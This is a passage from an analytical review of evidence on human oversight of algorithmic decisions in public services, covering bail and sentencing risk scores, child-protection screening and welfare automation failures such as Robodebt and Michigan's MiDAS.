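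The judge's decisions differed from the algorithm's recommendations in slightly over 30 percent of cases when the judge could not see them, and in about 25 percent when the judge could. In most of these disagreements, the algorithm was harsher than the judge.

Random assignment lets researchers measure the effect of the advice despite selective labels. Suppose 1,000 cases have advice and 1,000 don't. Each group should contain about the same unknown number, N, of people who would behave well on a signature bond. If the judge gives signature bonds to 600 such people without the advice and to 620 with it, the number who needlessly face cash bail falls from N − 600 to N − 620. The advice has therefore spared 20 people, whatever N is. Researchers can directly count misconduct by people with signature bonds.

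In the real trial, the advice did not significantly change the judge's error rate. This is limited evidence against the algorithm, because the advice changed few decisions; the judge's agreement with it rose by only 5.6 percentage points. If 5.6 percent of decisions switched and 60 percent of those switches were improvements, the error rate would have fallen by only about 1.1 points. A trial of this size could easily miss such a small effect. Ben-Michael and colleagues also describe their results as an illustration using interim data rather than the final analysis.

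The researchers could not calculate exactly how the algorithm would have done alone, but they could set limits. When the algorithm was harsher than the judge, the defendant had usually gone free, so the outcome was known. The outcome was uncertain when only the judge favoured cash bail. Among the cases without advice, there were 89 of these and 195 where only the algorithm favoured cash bail. In a simplified calculation, even if all 89 defendants would have behaved well, at least 53 of the 195 would have had to misbehave for the algorithm to match the judge's accuracy. Limits like this can be informative even when many outcomes are missing.

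Ben-Michael and colleagues used a more precise version and concluded that the algorithm alone did worse than the judge, mainly because it would have imposed cash bail needlessly on more people. In the preprint, the algorithm's error rate was significantly higher for missed court dates and new violent crime. A large language model also did worse than the judge, but it dated from 2024 at the latest, so the result is weak evidence about current models.

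### How both results can be true

The two studies tested different aspects of the algorithm. Angelova and colleagues tested how well it ranked defendants, after adjusting its cut-off to match each judge's release rate. Ben-Michael and colleagues tested its recommendations with the original cut-off. In cases where the judge received no advice, following the algorithm would have meant cash bail for 36 percent of defendants, compared with 25 percent under the judge's decisions.

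A hypothetical example shows how much this can matter. Of 100 defendants, 15 would misbehave if released without bail.

| | People given cash bail | Of whom would misbehave | Needless bail | Missed misconduct | Total errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge | 20 | 6 | 14 | 9 | 23 |
| Algorithm at its own cut-off | 35 | 10 | 25 | 5 | 30 |
| Algorithm at the judge's rate | 20 | 7 | 13 | 8 | 21 |

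This algorithm ranks people better than the judge but still makes more errors, because its designers set the cut-off too low. A court could correct this by changing the cut-off, without retraining the judge or rebuilding the score. But if missed misconduct were three times as bad as needless bail, the algorithm would do slightly less harm than the judge even at the current cut-off (40 units of harm versus 41).

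Other differences may have contributed. The mid-Atlantic city developed its score from data on its own defendants and updated it several times, while more than 40 counties use the PSA. The Dane County judge may also have resembled the better judges in the city. The advice could have improved the city judges' decisions even though they still did worse than the algorithm, as happened with participants in Green and Chen's laboratory experiments. Neither study supports a general claim that judges are better or worse than algorithms.

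### Political cover in Kentucky

In most courts, a score and a recommendation arrive together, so it is hard to tell which one affects the judge. *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright, 2025) separates their effects using a change in Kentucky law. Before June 2011, court staff phoned judges with details of each case and could tell them whether the defendant's risk was low, moderate or high. From then on, the law also recommended bail without money, or "lenient bail", for anyone at low or moderate risk. A judge who disagreed only had to give a brief reason, such as "flight risk".

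The recommendation covered 90 percent of cases, but judges had previously given lenient bail in only 32 percent. The rate of lenient bail then rose by about 15 percentage points among low- and moderate-risk defendants. Some of this increase may have come from another part of the law, which required judges to consider the risk level they had been free to ignore.

To isolate the recommendation's effect, Albright compared defendants just below and just above the line between moderate and high risk, which lay between scores of 13 and 14. Before the law, those just below the line were 6.5 percentage points more likely to get lenient bail than those just above it, partly because of their "moderate" label. Afterwards, the gap was 12.7 points. The 6.2-point increase is an estimate of the recommendation's effect. Albright calculates that judges had already been using the risk level in about 80 percent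 of cases, which puts the true effect between 4.6 and 6.2 points. Only 16 percent of defendants just above the line received lenient bail, so this is a relative increase of 30 to 40 percent.

Albright's explanation is that the recommendation shielded judges from blame. In a simple model, a judge requires money when

P × B > Q × D

Here P is the chance that the defendant will misbehave if released on lenient bail, and B is the blame the judge will face if that happens. Q is the chance that requiring money will keep the defendant in jail, and D is the burden on the judge of detaining someone. If Q is one half, D is 1 and B is 5, the judge will require money from anyone whose risk is above 10 percent. If the legislature's recommendation halves the blame, the threshold rises to 20 percent, even though the judge's estimate of the risk has not changed.

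The strongest evidence that judges were not simply learning about risk comes from people arrested for minor offences who had no risk factors. Judges could see without an algorithm that these people were low risk, yet their rate of lenient bail rose by about 15 percentage points, from 66 percent. This rules out new information as the main explanation, but it does not prove that blame was the reason. Judges may have wanted to respect the legislature's wishes, or to avoid having to give a reason. Albright measured bail decisions rather than defendants' later behaviour, so the study does not show whether the decisions became more accurate.

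The recommendation helped white defendants more than Black defendants. In an earlier draft with the same title, Albright (2024) found that lenient bail rose by 17.5 points for white defendants and 9.4 points for Black defendants. A racial gap opened between people with identical risk scores, where there had been no consistent gap before. If judges had always followed the recommendation, Black defendants would have been 3.3 points less likely than white defendants to get lenient bail, because their scores were higher on average. The actual difference was 9.3 points.

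Most of the new gap came from differences between judges. Judges who saw more Black defendants were less likely to follow the recommendation for defendants of either race, and when Albright accounted for how each judge responded to the recommendation, the gap shrank by about three-quarters. A court that checked only whether each judge treated Black and white defendants alike could therefore miss most of the disparity. The 2025 version leaves out this analysis, so the finding deserves less weight than the main result.

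### Sentencing in Virginia

Bail law often limits judges to asking whether the defendant will misbehave before trial. A judge passing sentence may also consider what punishment the crime deserves and whether that punishment will deter others. Virginia's legislature introduced a risk score in 2003 to help divert low-risk offenders from prison. *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (2024), by Megan Stevenson and Jennifer Doleac, studies the score's use.

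According to Dyevre and Shahvaroughi's account of that study, judges often departed from the score, and its influence declined over time. A simulation suggested that following the score consistently would have shortened sentences and reduced imprisonment while slightly increasing reoffending, which was broadly what the legislature wanted. But the simulation assumed that people in prison would have reoffended at the same rate as released people with the same score, so it did not solve the selective labels problem.

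Stevenson and Doleac found that a defendant's age, employment and marital status were associated with more lenient departures. Some of these departures may have been reasonable. A judge might consider a nineteen-year-old less to blame than an older offender, even though youth usually raises predicted risk. An evaluation based only on reoffending would classify this leniency as a mistake. However, Black defendants received longer sentences than the score alone would explain, and that is much harder to justify as serving a legitimate aim of sentencing.

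### How accurate the scores are

Researchers usually describe the accuracy of a risk score by its AUC ("area under the curve"). This is the chance that a randomly chosen person who misbehaved had a higher score than a randomly chosen person who did not. Suppose two defendants who missed court had scores of 5 and 3, and three who attended had scores of 4, 2 and 1. Matching each defendant who missed court with each who attended gives six pairs. The score ranks five of them correctly, so the AUC is 5 ÷ 6, or 0.83. Guessing would give an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect risk score would give 1.

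Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite a review of six pretrial scores with AUCs between 0.64 and 0.73. Larger studies of sentencing scores found AUCs between 0.57 and 0.75. If one defendant goes on to have the predicted outcome and another doesn't, a typical score therefore rates the first as riskier about two times in three. That leaves a person plenty of room to improve on the score, but the mid-Atlantic results show that a mediocre score can still beat most judges.

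AUC measures only how well a score ranks people by risk. If a score doubled every estimate, so that 10 percent became 20 and 30 percent became 60, its AUC would stay the same, but a judge who took the numbers literally would detain far too many people. Few studies report whether the estimated risks match the actual rates. Most also measure outcomes by arrests or convictions, which depend on how heavily the police patrol an area as well as on how people behave. Missed court dates are a more reliable measure.

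Most of these tools are also old or simple. One of the most widely used dates from the 1990s. The PSA's designers appear to have taken its weights from an ordinary regression and rounded them to make scoring easier. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi found only one court or parole system using advanced machine learning, Pennsylvania's parole board. More complex methods have not consistently done better in tests, perhaps because they use only a handful of facts about each person. A system that could read police reports and clinical notes would have far more information, but it might pick up the same noise that misleads judges.

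Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude that risk scores have so far had, at most, modest effects on bail and sentencing decisions. They cite an analysis of 22 studies that found a 37 percent fall in the odds of imprisonment and a 15 percent fall in the odds of reoffending. A 37 percent fall in the odds would reduce an imprisonment rate of 30 percent to about 21 percent, which is more than a modest change. But more than half of the studies had a serious risk of bias, so the estimates are not reliable. The conclusion also applies better to scores than to explicit recommendations, since Kentucky's recommendation had a large effect.

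### Whether bad overrides justify removing discretion

If nine judges in ten make decisions worse by overriding an algorithm, courts have a reason to stop them. One objection is that judges have aims the score leaves out. This objection is strong in sentencing but weaker in the city that Angelova and colleagues studied, where the law required judges to consider only misconduct before trial. Judges there might still care more about some kinds of misconduct than others, but when the researchers weighted each incident by its cost to society, 91 percent of judges still did worse than the algorithm. At least 74 percent did worse in every group of defendants the researchers examined by race, age, education or seriousness of charge.

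The law in that city did not allow judges to show mercy for other reasons, such as a defendant's sick child, unless those reasons affected the risk of misconduct. If the public wants judges to consider such reasons, legislators could change the law, and researchers could then evaluate overrides by the new standard. The less accurate judges did not appear to be trading accuracy for racial fairness, since the judges who were more accurate than the algorithm also tended to have smaller racial disparities.

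The tools are old and simple, which is a reason for caution about both limiting judges' discretion and preserving it. A bad cut-off or a poor local fit can make an algorithm worse than the judge it would replace, as in Dane County. But a better algorithm would make bad overrides more harmful. The case for limiting discretion therefore has to rest on a test of the tool in the court that would use it, at the cut-off the court intends to apply.

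Removing discretion from every judge would also lose what the better judges add. The figures from Angelova and colleagues imply that the weaker group handled about 78 percent of cases. Automating every decision would reduce the misconduct rate by 2.4 percentage points, while automating only the weaker group's decisions would reduce it by about 2.7 points (0.78 × 3.5), because the better judges would still outperform the algorithm. The extra gain is small and probably overstated, because the researchers used the same cases to sort the judges and to measure their performance.

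Deciding which judges should keep their discretion would also be difficult. The estimates for individual judges were too imprecise to classify most of them reliably, and a new judge would have no record. A court could instead restrict the kinds of override that have done badly, such as detaining low-risk people because they live in another state, and leave judges free to act on warnings about a victim or witness. In the Colorado child protection trial, teams that could disagree with the score for any reason did well, but they had the allegation to discuss. The judges in the mid-Atlantic city mostly had a written report, and much of the information it added to the score was of little use in predicting misconduct.

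## What citizens accept and how frontline staff use the tools

Governments often keep a person involved in automated decisions partly because they expect the public to insist on it. Survey experiments offer some support for this, especially when the official examines each case herself, though citizens can rarely tell whether she does. Studies of caseworkers and court staff found that some look at a tool's score only after making up their minds, and others change the answers used to calculate it.

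### How much human involvement people want

In *Fair Governance with Humans and Machines*, Hermstrüwer and Langenbach (2022) asked 1,598 Americans recruited online about three public decisions: where police should search people for weapons, which students a school should admit, and where to settle refugees. Each participant read about only one way of making these decisions, then rated its fairness and expected accuracy from 1 to 7.

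| Who decides | Fairness | Expected accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Official alone | 4.89 | 4.90 |
| Official with a program, always doing her own analysis | 5.20 | 5.20 |
| Official with a program, usually relying on it alone | 4.84 | 5.01 |
| Program alone, with no override | 4.64 | 4.83 |

Adding a program made the decision seem fairer only when the official always did her own analysis. When she usually relied on the program, participants rated the arrangement about the same as an official working alone. This suggests people care how much a reviewer does, at least when they are told how much that is. But the differences were small, and even full automation scored above 4, the midpoint of the scale.

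Participants expected the official and the program to be most accurate together, but the experiments that Vaccaro and colleagues reviewed found the opposite on average. When Hermstrüwer and Langenbach accounted for expected accuracy, participants' preference for the pair over the official alone shrank and was only borderline significant, while their dislike of full automation barely changed. Better information about accuracy might therefore weaken support for the pair without making people more willing to let a program decide alone.

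In Britain, cost and accuracy influenced people's choices between AISystems for public services more than human involvement did. Horvath, James and colleagues (2023), in *Citizens’ acceptance of artificial intelligence in public services*, asked 2,143 people to choose between pairs of systems for issuing work visas or parking permits. The systems differed in cost, accuracy, transparency and other features, and in whether officials made none, 25, 50 or 75 percent of "the decision". For visas, and for parking permits that depended on where people lived, respondents preferred systems in which officials made 75 percent of it. Human involvement had less effect on ratings of fairness than on these choices.

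Adding a human reviewer also did little to make up for a system's other faults, so an agency probably cannot win acceptance for an inaccurate program that way.

British respondents preferred to limit officials' share to 25 percent when parking permits depended on need and caring responsibilities and officials had wide discretion. This is surprising because judging need is usually thought to require a person. In a 2018 American experiment described in *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025), people thought algorithms were less fair than humans at tasks such as hiring, but about as fair at scheduling work. Perhaps the British respondents feared favouritism in sharing out parking spaces. Americans in the study by Hermstrüwer and Langenbach also rated human decisions as less fair in policing than in the other two settings. People's views of a human reviewer may depend on how much they trust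 the officials involved.

Acceptance may also depend on who would suffer from the program's mistakes. *False consensus biases AI against vulnerable stakeholders* (2024) describes a survey of 987 Americans, a fifth of them welfare claimants, who chose between a public servant and a faster but less accurate program. On average, they would give up 2.4 percentage points of accuracy to get a decision one week sooner, so cutting the wait from eight weeks to three would make up for a loss of 12 points. But claimants were more averse to the program than other people. A government that relied on the average would mostly be following the views of people whose payments were not at stake. The researchers had not registered their analysis in advance, so the result is exploratory.

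All these studies asked about hypothetical cases, and none measured whether people would obey a decision. Hermstrüwer and Langenbach cite earlier research linking perceived fairness to compliance, but in Dakar, property owners' responses to real tax bills depended on the amount rather than on who or what had set it. The Senegalese evidence is also unusual because nearly all research on citizens' views of algorithmic fairness comes from Western democracies. People may have become less accepting of AI since some of these surveys. Horvath and colleagues collected their answers in December 2019, and *Reduced AI Acceptance After the Generative AI Boom* (2025), based on two waves of a survey, found that acceptance later fell.

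### When a review reassures people but changes nothing

Acceptance means that people are content with how an office decides, while legitimacy, as used here, means that they have good reason to be. Suppose an official approves 1,000 automated refusals, spending ten seconds on each, and the office then tells claimants that a person has reviewed their case. Many may feel reassured, even though the official corrected no mistakes.

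*Human oversight of AI*, an article in the psychology magazine In-Mind, describes several reasons why a person's presence can be reassuring. People may assume that the reviewer can explain the decision, consider their circumstances, or be persuaded to change her mind. They may also expect someone to take responsibility if the decision goes wrong. These are good reasons to want a reviewer only if she understands the case and has the time and authority to act. Participants in the American experiment had read whether the official always did her own analysis or only sometimes did, but a claimant who receives a letter usually has no way to know.

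People who use an actual system may notice how little a human reviewer does. In *Balancing Automation and Discretion*, Aljuneidi, Heuten and colleagues (2026) had 43 people use a public-service kiosk that seemed automated but that researchers secretly controlled. According to a summary by the vendor OwnYourAI, fairness ratings did not differ significantly between ways of combining people and AI. But in interviews, participants wanted real dialogue and a chance to appeal, and found some of the oversight superficial. The interviews are more useful than the ratings, because a study of only 43 people could have missed a moderate difference in ratings.

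Who reviews a decision may also matter. Yurrita, Verma and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Effective Human Intervention in Algorithmic Decision-Making*, varied several features of human intervention and found that only the decision-maker's profile affected how competent, well-meaning and honest the intervention seemed to people. An agency could therefore raise acceptance by choosing a reviewer with impressive credentials, even if that reviewer had no more power to change the decision.

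### How caseworkers talked about a score

Whether a review deserves people's confidence depends on what officials do with the program's output. In Douglas County, Colorado, Eiermann and colleagues studied transcripts of 41 recorded meetings where child protection teams decided which reports to investigate. Teams spent an average of 12 minutes on each report, including about three on their initial discussion. Teams with access to the program's score looked at it after that discussion.

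When the score matched their decision, staff noted this and moved on, and the researchers never saw anyone question a matching score. This resembles selective adherence, although the transcripts do not show whether stereotypes played any part. The habit could also make teams too confident. Caseworkers often tried to guess the score, and one said she knew it would be high for a case with 29 "priors". A score that staff can predict from the family's file adds little to what they already know, and treating it as confirmation is the correlation neglect that Amin and colleagues model.

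Teams ignored scores near the middle of the scale. One caseworker called a 12 out of 20 "a very neutral number". But the scale ranks children by their predicted chance of entering foster care within two years, and even at a score of 20 that chance was only 35 percent. A child who scored 12 was therefore much more likely to stay at home than to be removed. The screen showed the percentage for each score, but the caseworkers discussed only the scores. Displaying the percentage more prominently might have helped, though a low chance of removal would not be enough to decide whether to visit.

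Caseworkers paid most attention to scores they disagreed with, usually to explain why the score was wrong. They argued that the algorithm gave too much weight to the past or to particular risk factors, such as alcohol, and that it missed context. Some of these arguments were sound, since the algorithm had no information about the new allegation and staff sometimes knew that a social worker was already helping the family. Others were guesses. For example, staff expected a parent's criminal record to raise the score, but the algorithm did not use criminal records. Staff had received three hours of training, and some admitted that they had not read the materials.

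In the two cases where a high score changed the decision, the score led a caseworker to go back to something unresolved in the allegation. In one case, a child had cuts that might have been scratches, and the team decided to investigate after seeing a score of 16. The other case involved alleged sexual abuse and a score of 20. The team had planned to take no action because colleagues were already handling an earlier report, but after seeing the score, the team alerted those colleagues to the new concerns.

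Transcripts are better evidence of what people do than their later recollections, but these caseworkers were still new to the tool and knew that researchers were recording them. Staff gave the score little chance to change their minds, but Eiermann and colleagues found no organised resistance and no sign that staff saw it as a threat to their authority.

### Officers who change the inputs

Some officials influence the score itself. Riley (2024) interviewed 74 people who work in or around American pretrial services and visited eight jurisdictions for *Overriding (In)justice*. Before a defendant sees a judge, pretrial officers gather information, calculate a risk score and send the court a recommendation. This recommendation may reflect several human decisions, although studies of judges usually treat it as the algorithm's output.

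Staff have to interpret many of the inputs. In one Virginia office, an officer counted defendants as employed if they worked 20 hours a week, while a colleague required 30 hours and excluded odd jobs. The state's instructions on "history of drug abuse" do not specify how far back to look. Two defendants with the same history can therefore receive different scores, even before anyone overrides a score.

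An officer may also choose answers based on the recommendation they produce. One told Riley that when a defendant was close to the line between release and detention, the officer would "play with" the answers about employment and drug use to see whether the recommendation changed. The officer sometimes kept the new answer if it seemed legitimate.

Virginia tells officers not to override more than 15 percent of recommendations, and they must justify each formal override in writing. But they can get around the limit by describing special circumstances in their report to the court, or by changing an input, which can make it look as if they followed the program. If an officer handles 100 cases, formally overrides 12 recommendations and reverses another 8 by changing inputs, the state will record that the officer followed the program in 88 percent of cases, when the true figure is 80. If the state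 later checks the program's accuracy, it will also count eight of the officer's decisions as the program's.

Fear of blame was one motive for overrides. Some officers recommended detention for people charged with rape or child sexual abuse, even if they had no criminal record and the program recommended release. One preferred to recommend detention and let the judge override it, so that a later crime would not "come back on" pretrial services. But the judge may fear blame just as much. If a recommendation to release protects a judge from blame, as Albright argues, a recommendation to detain removes that protection. A defendant could then stay in jail because the officer and the judge each wanted the other to take responsibility for releasing him.

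Other officers wanted to protect the defendant. One thought a homeless person who used heroin every day might die if released. The program predicted missed court dates and new arrests, not overdoses, so the officer had relevant information that it lacked. But she was replacing the program's definition of risk with her own. In *Challenging the Human-in-the-loop in Algorithmic Decision-making*, Tschiatschek, Stamboliev and colleagues (2024) argue that whoever chooses a program to achieve a social goal cannot control the result if officials are free to override it. They prove that even limiting overrides may not solve this, because the program that is best when officials follow all its recommendations may not be best once they have changed some of them.

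Closer supervision can reduce these differences but may also move discretion to other parts of the process. Kentucky calculates its scores in state-run call centres, using a tool that requires no interview. Its pretrial officers still write reports about defendants' finances, drug use and past conduct, and these reports can influence the judge.

### A score that sets someone's pay

Caseworkers at a child welfare agency in the American Midwest changed inputs to alter a payment, whereas Riley's officers did so to alter a recommendation. Saxena, Badillo-Urquiola and colleagues (2021) spent eight months at the agency for *A Framework of High-Stakes Algorithmic Decision-Making for the Public Sector*, attending 55 meetings and interviewing 20 people. Their framework treats each decision as the product of staff discretion, bureaucratic process and the algorithm. An office rule may therefore lead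 staff to do what looks like misusing an algorithm.

One of the agency's tools, CANS, was a scored assessment of a foster child's mental health needs. The state also used it to set foster parents' pay, with higher payments for children with greater needs. If foster parents helped a child recover, their pay could fall at the next six-monthly assessment. Some gave up the placement because they could no longer afford to support the child. Caseworkers therefore raised scores to keep the payments up, and new staff learned the practice from colleagues.

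This may have spared some children another move, but it also made their records unreliable. Anyone planning treatment would see needs that the caseworker had exaggerated, and an algorithm could be trained on them. The state could remove the reason for changing the assessment by setting payments separately from it, or by no longer cutting them as soon as a child improves. Training caseworkers further in how to complete the assessment would leave that reason in place.

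Staff preferred a tool called 7ei, which guides a team through seven topics related to a child's trauma and the carers' ability to help. Most interviewees valued it as a way to generate ideas. Managers had refused to combine the seven ratings into one number because they thought staff would be more likely to manipulate a single score. The preference for 7ei is understandable, but staff may also like it because it gives no verdict that could conflict with their own judgment. However, 11 of the 20 interviewees said 7ei added to an already heavy workload.

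Another state tool required staff to refer a child to a specialist anti-trafficking team if they ticked three lesser warning signs or one serious one. A caseworker might know that a teenager's older-looking "boyfriend" really was a boyfriend, but the rule did not let the caseworker use that knowledge. Because staff followed the tool faithfully, the specialists received many cases that did not need them and had less time for the ones that did.

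### Where staff accounts and measured effects disagree

Interviews can explain why staff change a score, but not how often they do it or how much harm it causes. Almost everyone Saxena and colleagues interviewed was frustrated with CANS, but we can't tell from this what share of scores were false. Riley concludes that pretrial tools are unlikely to guarantee racial equity or smaller jail populations. The interviews make this plausible because they show how officers can undo a recommendation. But officers intervened both for and against release, so interviews alone can't show whether they detained more people overall.

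Staff can also underestimate a tool's influence. Caseworkers in Douglas County generally said that the score did not change their minds, but the randomised trial there found that teams with scores were slightly more likely to investigate high-risk children. Both can be true, because if a score changes two decisions in every 100, staff will mostly remember the decisions that stayed the same.

Eiermann and colleagues also found no significant relationship between scores and decisions, and took this as further evidence that the scores had little effect. But in the larger Colorado trial, children had fewer injuries even though decisions did not follow the scores there either.

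The caseworkers' main criticism was that the score relied heavily on the past. The score in that trial did too, and its summary of the past may be why it helped. Staff can describe a tool's limitations accurately and still misjudge its value.

Officers can also misjudge their own corrections. A pretrial officer may have a thoughtful reason for every override, but many of the judges whose overrides increased misconduct in the mid-Atlantic city presumably had thoughtful reasons too. An agency would need to save both the original and the final answers to find out whether officers' changes help, then compare how well the score from each set predicts what defendants do. Officers might change fewer answers if they knew their changes were being tracked, so the agency should also have a second officer independently score a random sample of cases.

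## Documented failures in benefits and employment services

In several of the worst failures in welfare administration, the officials closest to the decision had almost no influence over the result. Dutch reviewers could not see why a program had flagged a family, Australia and Michigan removed much of the human checking, and Polish clerks nearly always accepted their program's answer.

These cases cannot show how often such systems fail. Inquiries, auditors and courts examined these systems because they had harmed so many people, while an office where staff correct a program's mistakes is unlikely to face an inquiry. Several of the failures also began with a law or policy that even a better reviewer would have had to apply.

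### Flags without reasons in the Netherlands

From 2013 the Dutch tax authority used a "risk classification model" to score childcare benefit applications, and officials checked the highest-scoring ones by hand. According to Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021), the officials received no information about why an application had scored highly. One factor in the score was whether the applicant was a Dutch citizen. In 2020 the Dutch Data Protection Authority found this use of nationality unlawful and discriminatory, and it later fined the tax authority €2.75 million for its handling of nationality data.

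When a model flags a family without explaining why, a reviewer may confirm a suspicion that has no basis. Suppose 30 percent of all families have some gap in their paperwork, such as a missing receipt, and a useless model picks 1,000 families at random. Reviewers who believe that all 1,000 are high risk search the files and find gaps in about 300. The office may conclude that the model works, although any random selection would have found about as many gaps. If the model then learns from these results, it will treat whatever those families have in common as a warning sign. Amnesty describes the Dutch model as self-learning, so it could have made this kind of error.

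If the system had shown the reasons for a family's score, an official could have seen that foreign citizenship had raised it and objected to the model itself, whatever she thought of the family. However, explanations made no significant difference on average in the experiments that Vaccaro and colleagues reviewed.

The model was only part of the scandal. The parliamentary inquiry's *Unprecedented Injustice* (2020) also blamed ministers, legislators and the administrative courts. The tax authority had interpreted the law to mean that parents lost the whole benefit if they could not prove they had paid their full share of childcare costs. A parent who received €10,000 and could not account for €200 might have to repay all €10,000. The highest administrative court accepted this interpretation until 2019. Officials also investigated childminding agencies and stopped payments to whole groups of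 their customers, so many parents came under suspicion without the model. Reviewers with better information could have spared some families an investigation, but the repayment rule would still have ruined others.

### Income averaging in Australia

Australia's Robodebt scheme compared the income people had reported while on benefits with the annual income their employers had reported to the tax office. Before the scheme, a compliance officer who found a discrepancy would usually investigate and could ask the employer for payslips. From 2016, the department left it to the person concerned to explain the discrepancy online. If they did not reply, or no longer had their payslips, the system spread their annual income evenly across the year and calculated a debt.

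Suppose someone earns A$26,000 between July and December, loses her job, and claims benefits from January to June. Averaging assigns A$1,000 to each of the year's 26 fortnights. She then appears to have hidden A$13,000 of earnings while on benefits, although she reported everything correctly.

In 2017 the Commonwealth Ombudsman reported that the department expected to carry out about 783,000 checks in a year, up from about 20,000 when staff did them by hand. The department could not realistically have employed enough officers to collect payslips for so many people. The government conceded in a 2019 court case that averaging income alone could not establish a debt. A Federal Court judge later put the unlawful debts at about A$1.76 billion, claimed from some 433,000 people.

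The absence of officers explains only part of the failure, because staff had applied averaging by hand in an early phase in 2015. Government lawyers had advised in 2014 that the method would need new legislation. The Royal Commission that investigated the scheme called it "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal" in its 2023 report. Officers told to average would have produced the same unlawful debts, but far more slowly, so fewer people would have suffered before someone successfully challenged the method.

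### Michigan's two reversal rates

Michigan offers a rare comparison between fraud findings that a program made alone and findings that also involved staff. In October 2013, the state's unemployment agency introduced a system called MiDAS to look for fraud in benefit claims. Undark's *Government's Use of Algorithm Serves Up False Fraud Charges* reports that, around the same time, the agency laid off hundreds of employees who had investigated fraud.

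*Cahoo v. Fast Enterprises LLC*, a decision of the US District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan, describes how MiDAS worked. When an employer's wage records did not match a claim, MiDAS sent the claimant a questionnaire. People who had chosen electronic mail had 10 days to answer, and others had 14. MiDAS treated a failure to respond as intentional fraud. It also found fraud when people chose certain multiple-choice answers, even if they said that any false information was unintentional. The program could not judge intent, which distinguishes fraud from a mistake.

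Patti Jo Cahoo, who brought the case, stopped receiving benefits in June 2013. The agency posted a questionnaire to her online account the following May, and she did not respond. A year later it demanded that she repay $7,095 in benefits and pay a $28,380 penalty.

The agency switched off automatic fraud findings in August 2015 and reviewed past cases. Michigan Talent Investment Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017) gives the final results:

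| How the agency made the original finding | Findings reviewed | Share reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Program alone | 40,195 | 85% |
| Program, followed by referral to an investigator | 22,589 | 44% |

The agency overturned 43,928 fraud findings in total, according to MIRS News Service's *UIA to refund $20.8M after nearly 70% fraud cases overturned* (2017). Michigan Public's *State review* (2016) reported the better-known error rate of 93 percent, which came from an earlier, partial review. That review covered about 22,000 cases, all decided by the computer alone, according to the Associated Press (2017).

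If the automated cases had been reversed at the same rate as those investigators handled, about 16,500 fewer findings would have been wrong. But the agency did not assign cases to investigators at random. According to the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *UIA reviewing remaining cases of potential fraud identified by computer* (2017), the cases with staff involvement also included contact with the claimant. The automated cases therefore probably included a larger share of people who never saw the questionnaire and whose silence counted as guilt. Some of the 41-point gap may reflect who answered the agency's messages rather than how well investigators judged the answers.

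The state said that most people whose fraud findings were reversed had still been overpaid, but had not intended to commit fraud. That distinction could be worth tens of thousands of dollars to someone like Cahoo, because the penalty for fraud was up to four times the overpayment.

### Why staff involvement did not prevent more errors

A reversal rate of 44 percent is very high for findings that an investigator had supposedly approved. Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017) gives the reasons as of when the agency had reviewed 14,454 of these cases and reversed 6,872. In 72 percent of the reversals, the agency had originally averaged a person's wages over a whole quarter. The US Department of Labor later disallowed this practice, which was the same mistake Robodebt made over a longer period.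 In another 15 percent, the agency reached the claimant and got new information, and in 7.5 percent it considered information that had arrived after the original decision.

Averaging therefore accounted for about 4,950 reversals. Without those cases, the agency would have reversed about 1,900 of the remaining 9,500 findings, or 20 percent. The largest source of error was the averaging rule, and the next largest was failure to reach the claimant. An investigator could have reached more claimants by making more phone calls, but could have avoided averaging only by refusing to follow the agency's policy. Even the reversals for averaging do not prove that the claimants were innocent, because the agency dropped these findings unless an employer supplied weekly wages, which many employers were slow to do.

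According to the court record, staff who made fraud findings could use the same "logic trees" as the program, including one that treated a failure to respond as fraud. Review by staff who apply the program's rules to the program's facts adds little except delay.

The records also make human involvement look greater than it was. An official testified that an examiner had decided the case of Kristen Mendyk, another claimant. But the computer log marked each step of the decision "batch", meaning automatic, and the steps took place within seconds of one another, between 8 p.m. and 1 a.m. In Cahoo's case, an examiner had opened the file, but the fraud finding resulted from her failure to reply. An auditor counting cases with "human involvement" might have included both.

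Claimants could not easily make up for what the investigators lacked. Lawyers who challenged the findings found that neither the agency nor the state could produce evidence to support them, according to the University of Michigan's Ford School (2024). FOX 17's *New state audit highlights state unemployment agency's alleged shortcomings* (2016) reported the state auditor's conclusion that year that the agency needed to do better at telling people why it was accusing them. People who do not know what they are accused of cannot know what evidence to offer in their defense.

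MiDAS might have had a reviewer from the start. CSG, a consulting company that worked on the project, suggested that the program only recommend decisions for an examiner to review. But the examiner would have needed a manager's approval only to disagree with the program. Allegheny County's similar rule for high scores seems to have made staff slightly worse at catching errors. CSG also advised the agency to change a culture in which staff hesitated to find fraud because the penalties seemed too harsh. A reviewer working under those conditions would probably have caught some errors, but fewer than people would expect from a review.

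The money MiDAS brought in may have made its errors less visible to managers, since an agency that judged the system by its collections would have considered it very successful. MIRS reported that the fund that received penalties and interest grew from $3.1 million to $102.5 million in four years, partly because of MiDAS.

Michigan has since banned fraud findings that no person has verified. The figures support that law, since findings with some staff involvement were reversed much less often. But the reasons for the reversals suggest that verification will achieve little if staff only apply the old rules to the same file.

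### Polish clerks who rarely disagreed

Poland kept people in the process and gave them the power to disagree, but they rarely used it. In 2014 its job centres began sorting unemployed people into three profiles after a computer-based interview, as *What Makes an Ideal Unemployed Person?* describes. The clerk entered answers from fixed lists. The question about the main obstacle to finding work had 22 possible answers, according to HIIG, a German institute for internet research. The profile determined what help someone could apply for. About 2 percent of people were in the first profile, 65 percent in the second and 33 percent in the third, which offered the least support.

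A clerk could change the profile but reportedly did so in fewer than 1 case in 100, which limits how many errors clerks could have corrected. For example, if the program assigned the wrong profile to 150 of every 1,000 people and clerks changed at most 10 profiles, at least 140 errors would remain even if every change was right.

The low override rate probably does not reflect staff confidence in the program. In the government's own evaluation, 44 percent of local job centres called profiling useless in their daily work, and 80 percent thought the system should change, according to AlgorithmWatch's *Poland*. Automation bias, which has had mixed support in experiments, is therefore unlikely to be the whole explanation. HIIG's simpler explanation is that the rules made it difficult to change someone's category. Clerks with queues of people waiting may have decided that a correction was not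 worth the trouble.

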